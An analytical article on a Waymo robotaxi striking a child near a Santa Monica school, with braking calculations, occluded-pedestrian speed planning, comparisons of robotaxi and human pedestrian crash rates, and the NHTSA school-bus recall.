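Waymo published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, five days after the crash. The company said the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model in the post, but the description fits NIEON.

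Waymo has published very little to support these numbers. Its post doesn't give the response time of the car or the modelled human, the deceleration, or the car's distance from the child when she appeared. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the crash report lists a speed of 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too. The NTSB confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but gives no impact speed.

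The speeds alone are enough to work out how much sooner the car must have braked. Suppose that the car and the modelled human both brake at a steady 0.8 g and reach the child at the same point on the road. The difference in their response times is then:

Δt = (v_h² − v_m²) / (2a·v)

Here v is the approach speed, v_h is the modelled human's impact speed, v_m is the machine's impact speed and a is the deceleration. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The car therefore began braking about 2 metres before the modelled human would have, or 0.27 seconds sooner at 17 mph.

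A difference of 0.27 seconds is believable. A machine saves about 0.2 seconds by not having to move a foot to the brake, so it could have gained most of that difference without recognising the child any faster.

Harder braking is a less likely explanation. If the car and the modelled human (NIEON) had started braking at the same moment, the car would have needed to brake 2.7 times as hard. NIEON already brakes close to the limit on a dry road, so the car could not have braked that much harder.

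The car may also have had a better view than a human driver would. The child came from the left, where a US driver sits, close to the queue and well behind the front bumper. Sensors at the car's front corners could have seen into the gap between the queuing cars sooner. Waymo has not said whether the modelled human sees the child when she becomes visible from the driver's seat or when the sensors detect her. If the model uses the driver's view, part of the 0.27 seconds comes from the car seeing her earlier rather than responding faster.

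### How much slower would have been enough?

Calculating the speed at which each driver could have stopped also requires assuming a response time for the car. If it was 0.3 seconds, the child appeared 5.5 metres ahead of the car, and the modelled human took 0.57 seconds to respond. The table uses these values and varies only the approach speed.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, machine (0.3 s) | Impact speed, attentive human (0.57 s) |
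|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | None | None (stops just short) |
| 15 mph | None (stops 0.6 m short) | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

The automated vehicle would have stopped short of the child from about 16 mph, and an attentive human driver from about 13 mph. The automated vehicle's faster response therefore raised the speed from which it could stop in time by about 3 mph. A human driving 4 mph slower than the Waymo would have avoided the child, but the same human driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit her without slowing.

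Neither threshold depends much on the assumptions. The next table shows both thresholds for different decelerations and car response times. The last row instead uses NIEON's published braking for both drivers and a human response time of 0.63 seconds, which the published formula gives for an abrupt emergency.

| Assumptions | Machine responds sooner by | Machine could stop from | Human could stop from |
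|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 g, machine responds in 0.3 s | 0.27 s | 16 mph | 13 mph |
| 0.6 g, machine responds in 0.3 s | 0.36 s | 16 mph | 13 mph |
| 1.0 g, machine responds in 0.3 s | 0.21 s | 16 mph | 13 mph |
| 0.8 g, machine responds in 0.1 s | 0.27 s | 16 mph | 12 mph |
| 0.8 g, machine responds in 0.5 s | 0.27 s | 16 mph | 14 mph |
| NIEON's braking, human responds in 0.63 s | 0.25 s | 16 mph | 14 mph |

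The machine's threshold stays close to 16 mph because the car had already lost most of its speed when it reached the child. Braking at 0.8 g from 6 mph, it needed less than half a metre more to stop, so approaching only 1 mph slower could have prevented the contact. But all six rows rely on Waymo's two impact speeds, and if either is wrong, the thresholds change.

Waymo's comparison favours human drivers in one respect. With the child 5.5 metres ahead, a driver who took longer than 0.72 seconds to respond would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Many attentive drivers take longer than that when something surprises them, and a driver looking at a phone would take longer still.

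A slower car might have missed the child even without being able to stop, because she would have had more time to cross. She came from the car's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. If she was running at 3 metres per second, another 0.1 seconds would have taken her 30 centimetres further, perhaps far enough for the car to miss her.

The modelled human brakes later and so reaches the same point on the road about 0.2 seconds sooner. At that moment, the child would have been about half a metre further to the left, in front of the middle of the car. That fits Waymo's claim that a human would also have hit her.

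A car that drove more slowly along the whole street would also have been further back when the child stepped out. At 15 mph instead of 17, it would have taken almost 0.9 seconds longer to cover the previous 50 metres. It would be unfair to credit a slower driver for this, because arriving later could just as easily put a car in the path of a different child. Both tables therefore keep the distance to the child fixed.

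### Would a careful driver have slowed down?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, argues that a quick response is not enough. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he said that a careful and competent human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

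Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants Waymo to release its video. She said it would show what the child was doing before coming out from behind the car. That could matter as much as the car's response time. If the sensors picked up a door opening or feet moving under a car, there was a reason to slow down before the child came into view.

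Taking another route would have only partly solved the problem, because the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school. Waymo could have moved the drop-off point or sent the empty car away along a different street, but slowing down would have been simpler. On the assumptions above, Koopman's careful human would have needed to slow to about 13 mph to avoid the child, which would have added four seconds to a 100-metre stretch.

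Teamsters California made the strongest demand. It wants the state to suspend Waymo's operating permit indefinitely, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. The union body also objects to robotaxis because they threaten its members' jobs. A single crash with minor injuries is weak support for an indefinite suspension, since it does not show how often Waymo's cars hit children compared with other cars.

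*A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid*, from the motoring website The Autopian, argues that a human driver would probably have hit the child too, and that 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit. It does not mention the 15 mph stretch that ended 12 metres earlier. It also questions what more the car could reasonably have done, since driving ever more slowly or honking every few metres would soon become unacceptable.

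Leonora Camner, a parent speaking for Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, told Santa Monica Next that distracted and speeding drivers were the most persistent threat to children. She said some parents saw Waymo's consistent speeds, quick reactions and strict obedience to stop signs as a benefit. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports a similar point from William Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who said Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people.

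Koopman and his opponents compare the Waymo to different kinds of human driver. If most drivers pass the school at 25 mph, replacing them with Waymos travelling at 17 mph would make the street safer, even if the Waymos responded no faster. But a careful driver at 13 mph could still do better than the Waymo did. The replies therefore support the claim that Waymos are safer than ordinary traffic, but they do not answer Koopman, whose standard is a competent and careful driver, as it is in the UN rules for automated driving.

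Neither side has produced measurements of how fast people drive along 24th Street at drop-off time. A speed survey on a few school mornings would show how common Koopman's careful driver is. It should count only drivers with a clear lane ahead, because drivers in the queue go slowly whether or not they are careful.

It is also unclear whether the Waymo was limiting its speed to 17 mph because of the school traffic or was speeding up towards 25 mph. The child crossed behind the fourth car in the queue, so if each car took up about 6 metres, she was only about 25 metres from the junction where the Waymo had turned. The planned path that NHTSA asked for would settle this, because it records what the car was going to do next.

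### Choosing a speed for people the car cannot see

The planning software in an automated vehicle can allow for people its sensors have not detected. One method is to plan as if someone just out of sight at the edge of the parked cars is about to run out. The software sets an upper limit on that hypothetical person's speed, then chooses a speed from which the car could stop in time.

Suppose the car passes at a sideways distance s from the parked cars, and the hidden person can move at most at speed u. They need a time of s/u to reach the car's path. If the car keeps a constant speed v, it covers a distance v·s/u in that time. Anyone who steps out closer to the car than that reaches its path only after its front has passed. The car must be able to stop for anyone who steps out further ahead, so its stopping distance must be no longer than v·s/u:

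v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·s/u

Dividing both sides by v and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

v = 2a(s/u − t)

As before, t is the response time and a is the deceleration. If s/u is less than t, the person reaches the car's path before the car begins to brake, and no speed satisfies the rule.

For example, a child running out from a row of parked cars at 3 metres per second takes 0.5 seconds to reach the path of a car passing 1.5 metres away. If the car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²), its highest safe speed is 2 × 7.85 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 3.1 metres per second (about 7 mph).

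The next table shows how much the answer changes with the speed the planner assumes for the hidden person. The last column compares the machine's safe speed with a steady 25 mph, ignoring the time spent slowing down and speeding up again.

| Assumed speed of the hidden person | Safe speed, machine (0.3 s) | Safe speed, attentive human (0.57 s) | Machine's extra time per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 25 mph | 15 mph | Under 1 s |
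| 2 m/s (hurrying) | 16 mph | 6 mph | 5 s |
| 3 m/s (running) | 7 mph | None | 23 s |

If the planner assumes a running child, a trip with one kilometre of parked cars takes almost four minutes longer. An attentive human driver could not obey the same rule at any speed when passing the cars. People drive past parked cars all the time, so they accept some risk that a child will run out too close for them to stop.

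Small changes in the car's performance also matter. If its brakes take 0.15 seconds to reach full force, the safe speed in the example falls from 7 to about 4 mph. Widening the gap to the parked cars from 1.5 to 2.5 metres has a much larger effect, raising the safe speed from 7 to 19 mph. A planner can widen the gap by steering towards the far side of its lane, if nobody is there.

By the same rule, the Waymo at 17 mph could have stopped for anyone moving at up to about 1.9 metres per second if it passed the queue with a gap of 1.5 metres and responded in 0.3 seconds. That includes an adult walking briskly but not a running child. With a gap of 2.4 metres, it could have stopped for a child running at 3 metres per second, but the NTSB has not published the width of the gap.

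The rule does not prevent every contact at short distances. Someone who steps out very close to the car avoids its front only if the car keeps going, but a car that detects a person will normally brake. The car may then still be moving slowly across their path when they reach it. The person could also run into its side. A planner designed to avoid every such contact has to set a lower speed than the formula gives.

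### Who decides what a hidden child might do?

In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published a general version of this reasoning called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It is a set of mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance, giving way and avoiding crashes, including a rule to take care where the view is limited. A car that follows the rules should not cause a collision as long as everyone else behaves within the limits the researchers assumed.

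Its rule for following another car resembles the formula given earlier for avoiding a rear-end crash. The main addition is that the following car may accelerate as hard as it can during its response time. The rule then assumes that the car in front brakes at the highest rate anyone could reasonably expect, while the car behind brakes at a lower rate that it can reliably achieve.

For a hidden pedestrian, the crucial assumption is their highest reasonable speed. Setting a limit is useful for engineers, since no car could guarantee safety against a person who might move at any speed. But the limit also determines in advance which collisions count as the car's responsibility. If a designer assumes that hidden pedestrians walk, the guarantee does not cover a child who runs out, and the car may hit that child without having broken the rules.

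IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE, lists assumptions of this kind that a developer's safety model must make about other road users in common situations, including when something blocks the view. They include how fast a person might move, how hard another vehicle might brake and how long its driver might take to respond.

The standard does not set the values of these assumptions. Based on the table above, one developer could assume that hidden pedestrians walk and let its car pass parked cars at 25 mph, while another could assume that they run and limit its car to 7 mph. Both would have made the required kind of assumption, so a regulator needs to see the developer's numbers to judge whether a car is cautious enough.

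A single value for all streets would be a poor choice because children are much more likely to run out beside a school at 8:30 in the morning than beside an office car park at midnight. A developer could assume running children near the school and walking adults near the car park. The car would then lose time only where the danger is greatest, which is close to what Koopman says a careful driver does.

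### Planning with probabilities

Some planners estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden, instead of always assuming that someone is. They weigh the chance and severity of a collision against the time lost by slowing down. Suppose that slowing from 17 to 13 mph beside a queue adds four seconds and would prevent a collision whenever a child runs out. If a child runs out once in every 100,000 passes, the cars lose about 110 hours for each collision they prevent, compared with just over one hour if it happens once in every 1,000.

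These frequencies are invented, but they show why the time of day and the school matter so much. The calculation also depends on good estimates of rare events. A company with a large fleet could count how often people step out from between stopped cars on each street at each hour. But it would have few examples of a child running out at the worst moment, so it would have to estimate that risk from near misses and simulations.

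Queues are harder to plan for than buildings or hedges, because they form and clear within minutes and do not appear on a map. Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021), in *I Know You Can't See Me*, studied this problem at junctions. They distinguish drivers who ignore the spaces they cannot see from drivers who allow for what might be there. Their measure of risk compares two versions of the same scene:

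risk = gap if everyone could see everyone − gap if drivers ignore hidden spaces

Each gap is the smallest distance between the vehicles as they pass. If two cars would pass 5 metres apart with a clear view but only 1 metre apart when a van hides them from each other, the van adds a risk of 4 metres. If one of the drivers was going to wait for the van anyway, the van may add no risk. The measure therefore depends on what the drivers would do as well as on what blocks their view.

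Kahn and colleagues applied it to recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian junction. In the recordings alone, they found only two scenes in which a blocked view would lead to a collision. They then added simulated vehicles in places that would block someone's view and found far more such scenes. They left out any scene in which the drivers could still avoid the crash with an emergency manoeuvre once they saw each other.

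The study covers vehicles, not pedestrians, and tests planners without proposing a safe speed. Its method would still suit school streets, because a developer could take a recording of an ordinary drive past a school, add a queue of stopped cars with a child between two of them, and measure how fast the planner approaches.

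## What crash records show about pedestrians and children

Researchers measure how often robotaxis hit people by dividing crashes by miles driven, then compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's robotaxis have now driven enough miles to show a large reduction in pedestrian injuries, but nobody has published a comparable figure for children.

### The 68% figure

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS made the main independent comparison. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded duplicates and events that happened on private property, with the automation off, or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes. Of these, 159 met or might have met the study's criteria for a police-reportable crash, and 64 of those involved a Waymo driving with nobody at the wheel.

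Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The human figures cover all drivers on those roads, including drunk and distracted ones. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

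The reduction varied between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about equal, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The San Francisco result probably understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, where dense streets usually have more crashes per mile, while the human figures include Oakland and the suburbs.

One of Waymo's 64 crashes involved hitting a pedestrian. Human drivers would have hit about four over the same distance, but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. The result also depends on a few judgements about severity. Across all companies, the researchers found 39 crashes in which an automated vehicle and a pedestrian touched, and they excluded 33 as too minor for a police report. Counting one more of Waymo's would have doubled its rate of pedestrian crashes.

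### Waymo's figures for pedestrian injuries

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The method comes from a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, however minor and whoever was at fault.

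The table sets Waymo's figures beside those of Teoh and colleagues.

| Source and road user | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) |
| IIHS, cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) |
| IIHS, motorcyclists | 1 | 2.5 | 60% fewer (94% fewer to 181% more) |
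| Waymo, pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer (84% to 97% fewer) |
| Waymo, cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer (74% to 94% fewer) |
| Waymo, motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer (63% to 92% fewer) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows reflect uncertainty in its crash counts but not in the human benchmark. Waymo vehicles injured pedestrians in only seven crashes, but the reduction would still be 85% if there had been 14.

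The result has also been stable. In an earlier edition, with data through December 2025, Waymo reported five pedestrian injury crashes in 170.7 million miles, 92% fewer than the 66 expected.

### Two very different human benchmarks

The human benchmark is less certain than Waymo's count of its own crashes. Waymo assumes that human drivers would have had 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the rate of pedestrian crashes at 0.08 per million miles, about a quarter as high, even though their figure includes crashes without injuries.

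Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. That estimate is national and covers all kinds of crash, so it may be wrong for pedestrians in these cities. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's reduction becomes 89%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two analyses handle location. Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy parts of the city, while Teoh and colleagues use one average for the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since a robotaxi downtown meets far more pedestrians per mile than a commuter in the suburbs.

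At Teoh and colleagues' lower rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 23 pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had seven, which is 69% fewer, with an interval of 37 to 88%. Waymo's cars therefore seem to injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage data do not include it. This may make Waymo look worse relative to human drivers. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

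### How much of the reduction comes from braking?

Alcohol, texting and sleepiness don't impair Waymo's driving system, which Waymo designs to keep to the speed limit. Waymo's cars also drive different routes from most people. Their crash rate depends on all of these differences, as well as on how soon they brake.

If sobriety, lower speeds and obeying traffic signals prevented 85% of pedestrian injuries, and quicker braking prevented half of the rest, injuries would fall by 92.5%. They would fall by the same amount if the first three factors prevented 92.5% and quicker braking prevented none.

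A comparison with attentive drivers would remove some of these factors, but Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for drivers like NIEON because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and watching the road.

Newer cars offer a partial substitute, since many have automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, that covered about 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the newer cars' safety features closed little of the gap. But the claims include every kind of crash, so the study doesn't measure how much these features help pedestrians.

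Faster braking also makes no difference in some collisions. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues found 20 reportable collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and riders of devices such as scooters. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only three. In the others, the person ran or rode into the automated vehicle, or the crash involved several vehicles.

Crash records show braking most clearly in collisions between vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have. When two vehicles on crossing paths collided at a junction, the automated vehicle was already stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. Some of the stationary vehicles may have made an emergency stop before being hit, while others may have been waiting.

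Impact speeds would be better evidence of quick braking. Waymo reports that 41% of its collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But that figure excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and Waymo says there is no reliable comparable figure for human drivers.

Empty cars also make injury rates harder to compare, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has no occupant to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Pedestrian injury figures are largely unaffected, because the person at risk is outside the car.

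The problem does affect Waymo's broader claim, announced in September 2026, that at least 841 people had avoided injury because of its cars. The figure is the number of expected injury crashes minus the number that occurred, assuming at least one person injured in each. About a tenth of it comes from pedestrian crashes and nearly half from collisions between vehicles at junctions, where obeying signals and giving way may matter more than an emergency stop.

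### Robotaxi companies other than Waymo

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Two of those crashes involved hitting a pedestrian, but without Cruise's mileage, it is impossible to tell from them whether its cars were more or less dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers.

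Jang compares the share of each group's crashes that belongs to each type. This method doesn't require mileage, so the comparison includes every company, but it doesn't measure how often their cars crash. If a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every type, the shares would stay the same.

The federal data can also mislead anyone studying the whole industry. Waymo enters "none" as the operator type when its cars drive themselves, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes marked "none" gets 455 from Waymo and one from another company.

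The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model classified only seven of these correctly, apparently because it followed the companies' wording. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of description, so they may also have undercounted such crashes.

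### Why there is no rate for children

Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study separates children from adults. Waymo's count of pedestrian injury crashes rose from five to seven in the first half of 2026, and the Santa Monica crash is probably one of the two added. The published totals do not show how many of the other six involved a child.

A rate for children also needs a benchmark for human drivers. Police records usually give a pedestrian's age, so researchers could calculate this benchmark for the streets where Waymo drives. Until they do, any comparison depends almost entirely on assumptions.

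If a tenth of the 93 expected crashes would have injured a child, and the Santa Monica crash was Waymo's only one that did, Waymo would have had one such crash instead of about nine. That would be a reduction of 89%, and the smallest reduction in the interval would be 40%. If the share was a twentieth instead, and three of Waymo's seven crashes involved children, the reduction would be 35%, with an interval from 87% fewer crashes to 89% more.

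Even a correct count would not show how well robotaxis protect children near schools, because robotaxis may pass schools at drop-off time more or less often than parents do. A rate per mile driven near schools during those hours would be a better measure, but it would be based on even fewer crashes.

### How many miles would be enough?

To show that an automated vehicle halves some kind of crash, a company needs to drive far enough for human drivers to have had about 25 of them. A vehicle that really halves the rate will then have 12 or 13 on average. A count of 15 or fewer would be convincingly below 25 by the usual 5% standard, and the vehicle has about an 80% chance of achieving it. The required distance is therefore:

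M = 25 / r

M is the distance in millions of miles, and r is the number of such crashes human drivers have per million miles. The formula treats r as known exactly.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed to show a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injury crash, Waymo's benchmark | 0.34 | 73 million |
| Pedestrian crash, IIHS rate | 0.084 | 300 million |
| Child pedestrian injury crash, if a tenth of Waymo's benchmark | 0.034 | 730 million |
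| Fatal crash of any kind, IIHS rate | 0.022 | 1.1 billion |
| Child pedestrian death, US average | 0.00005 | 465 billion |

The last row divides the 172 child pedestrian deaths of 2024 by the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Waymo added at least 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need about 2,500 years to show that it had halved child pedestrian deaths. The lack of such deaths so far is therefore almost no evidence about this risk.

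Larger reductions take far fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's cars prevented 90% of child injuries, Waymo would need only enough miles for human drivers to have had about six crashes that injured a child. If the human rate for children is a tenth of the benchmark for all pedestrians, that is about 175 million miles, which Waymo has already driven. A useful estimate for child injuries may be possible now if Waymo published the ages of the pedestrians its cars have hit and researchers built a matching benchmark for human drivers.

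### Failures that quick braking does not prevent

Some of the most serious robotaxi failures have had little to do with response time. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. After the first contact, the car needed to detect that someone was trapped and stay where it was.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Investigators documented similar cases in Austin, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*.

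Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the bus was still stopped. In such cases, the failure came after the car had braked.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy worked and what caused the later incidents.

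NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If those reports are accurate, the update did not end the problem, though it may have reduced it. Most of NHTSA's investigation took place after the update, when Waymo's cars were also driving more miles, so later incidents could outnumber earlier ones even if each car passed buses less often.

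Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is weak evidence that the violations stopped, since a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket. The query, however, is not a finding that the remedy failed.

These incidents don't affect Waymo's crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. A car that drives past a stopped school bus puts children at risk each time, but it appears in crash records only if it hits someone or causes damage. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met before and after it, and how many they passed. The public version of Waymo's filing leaves out even the total number of incidents.
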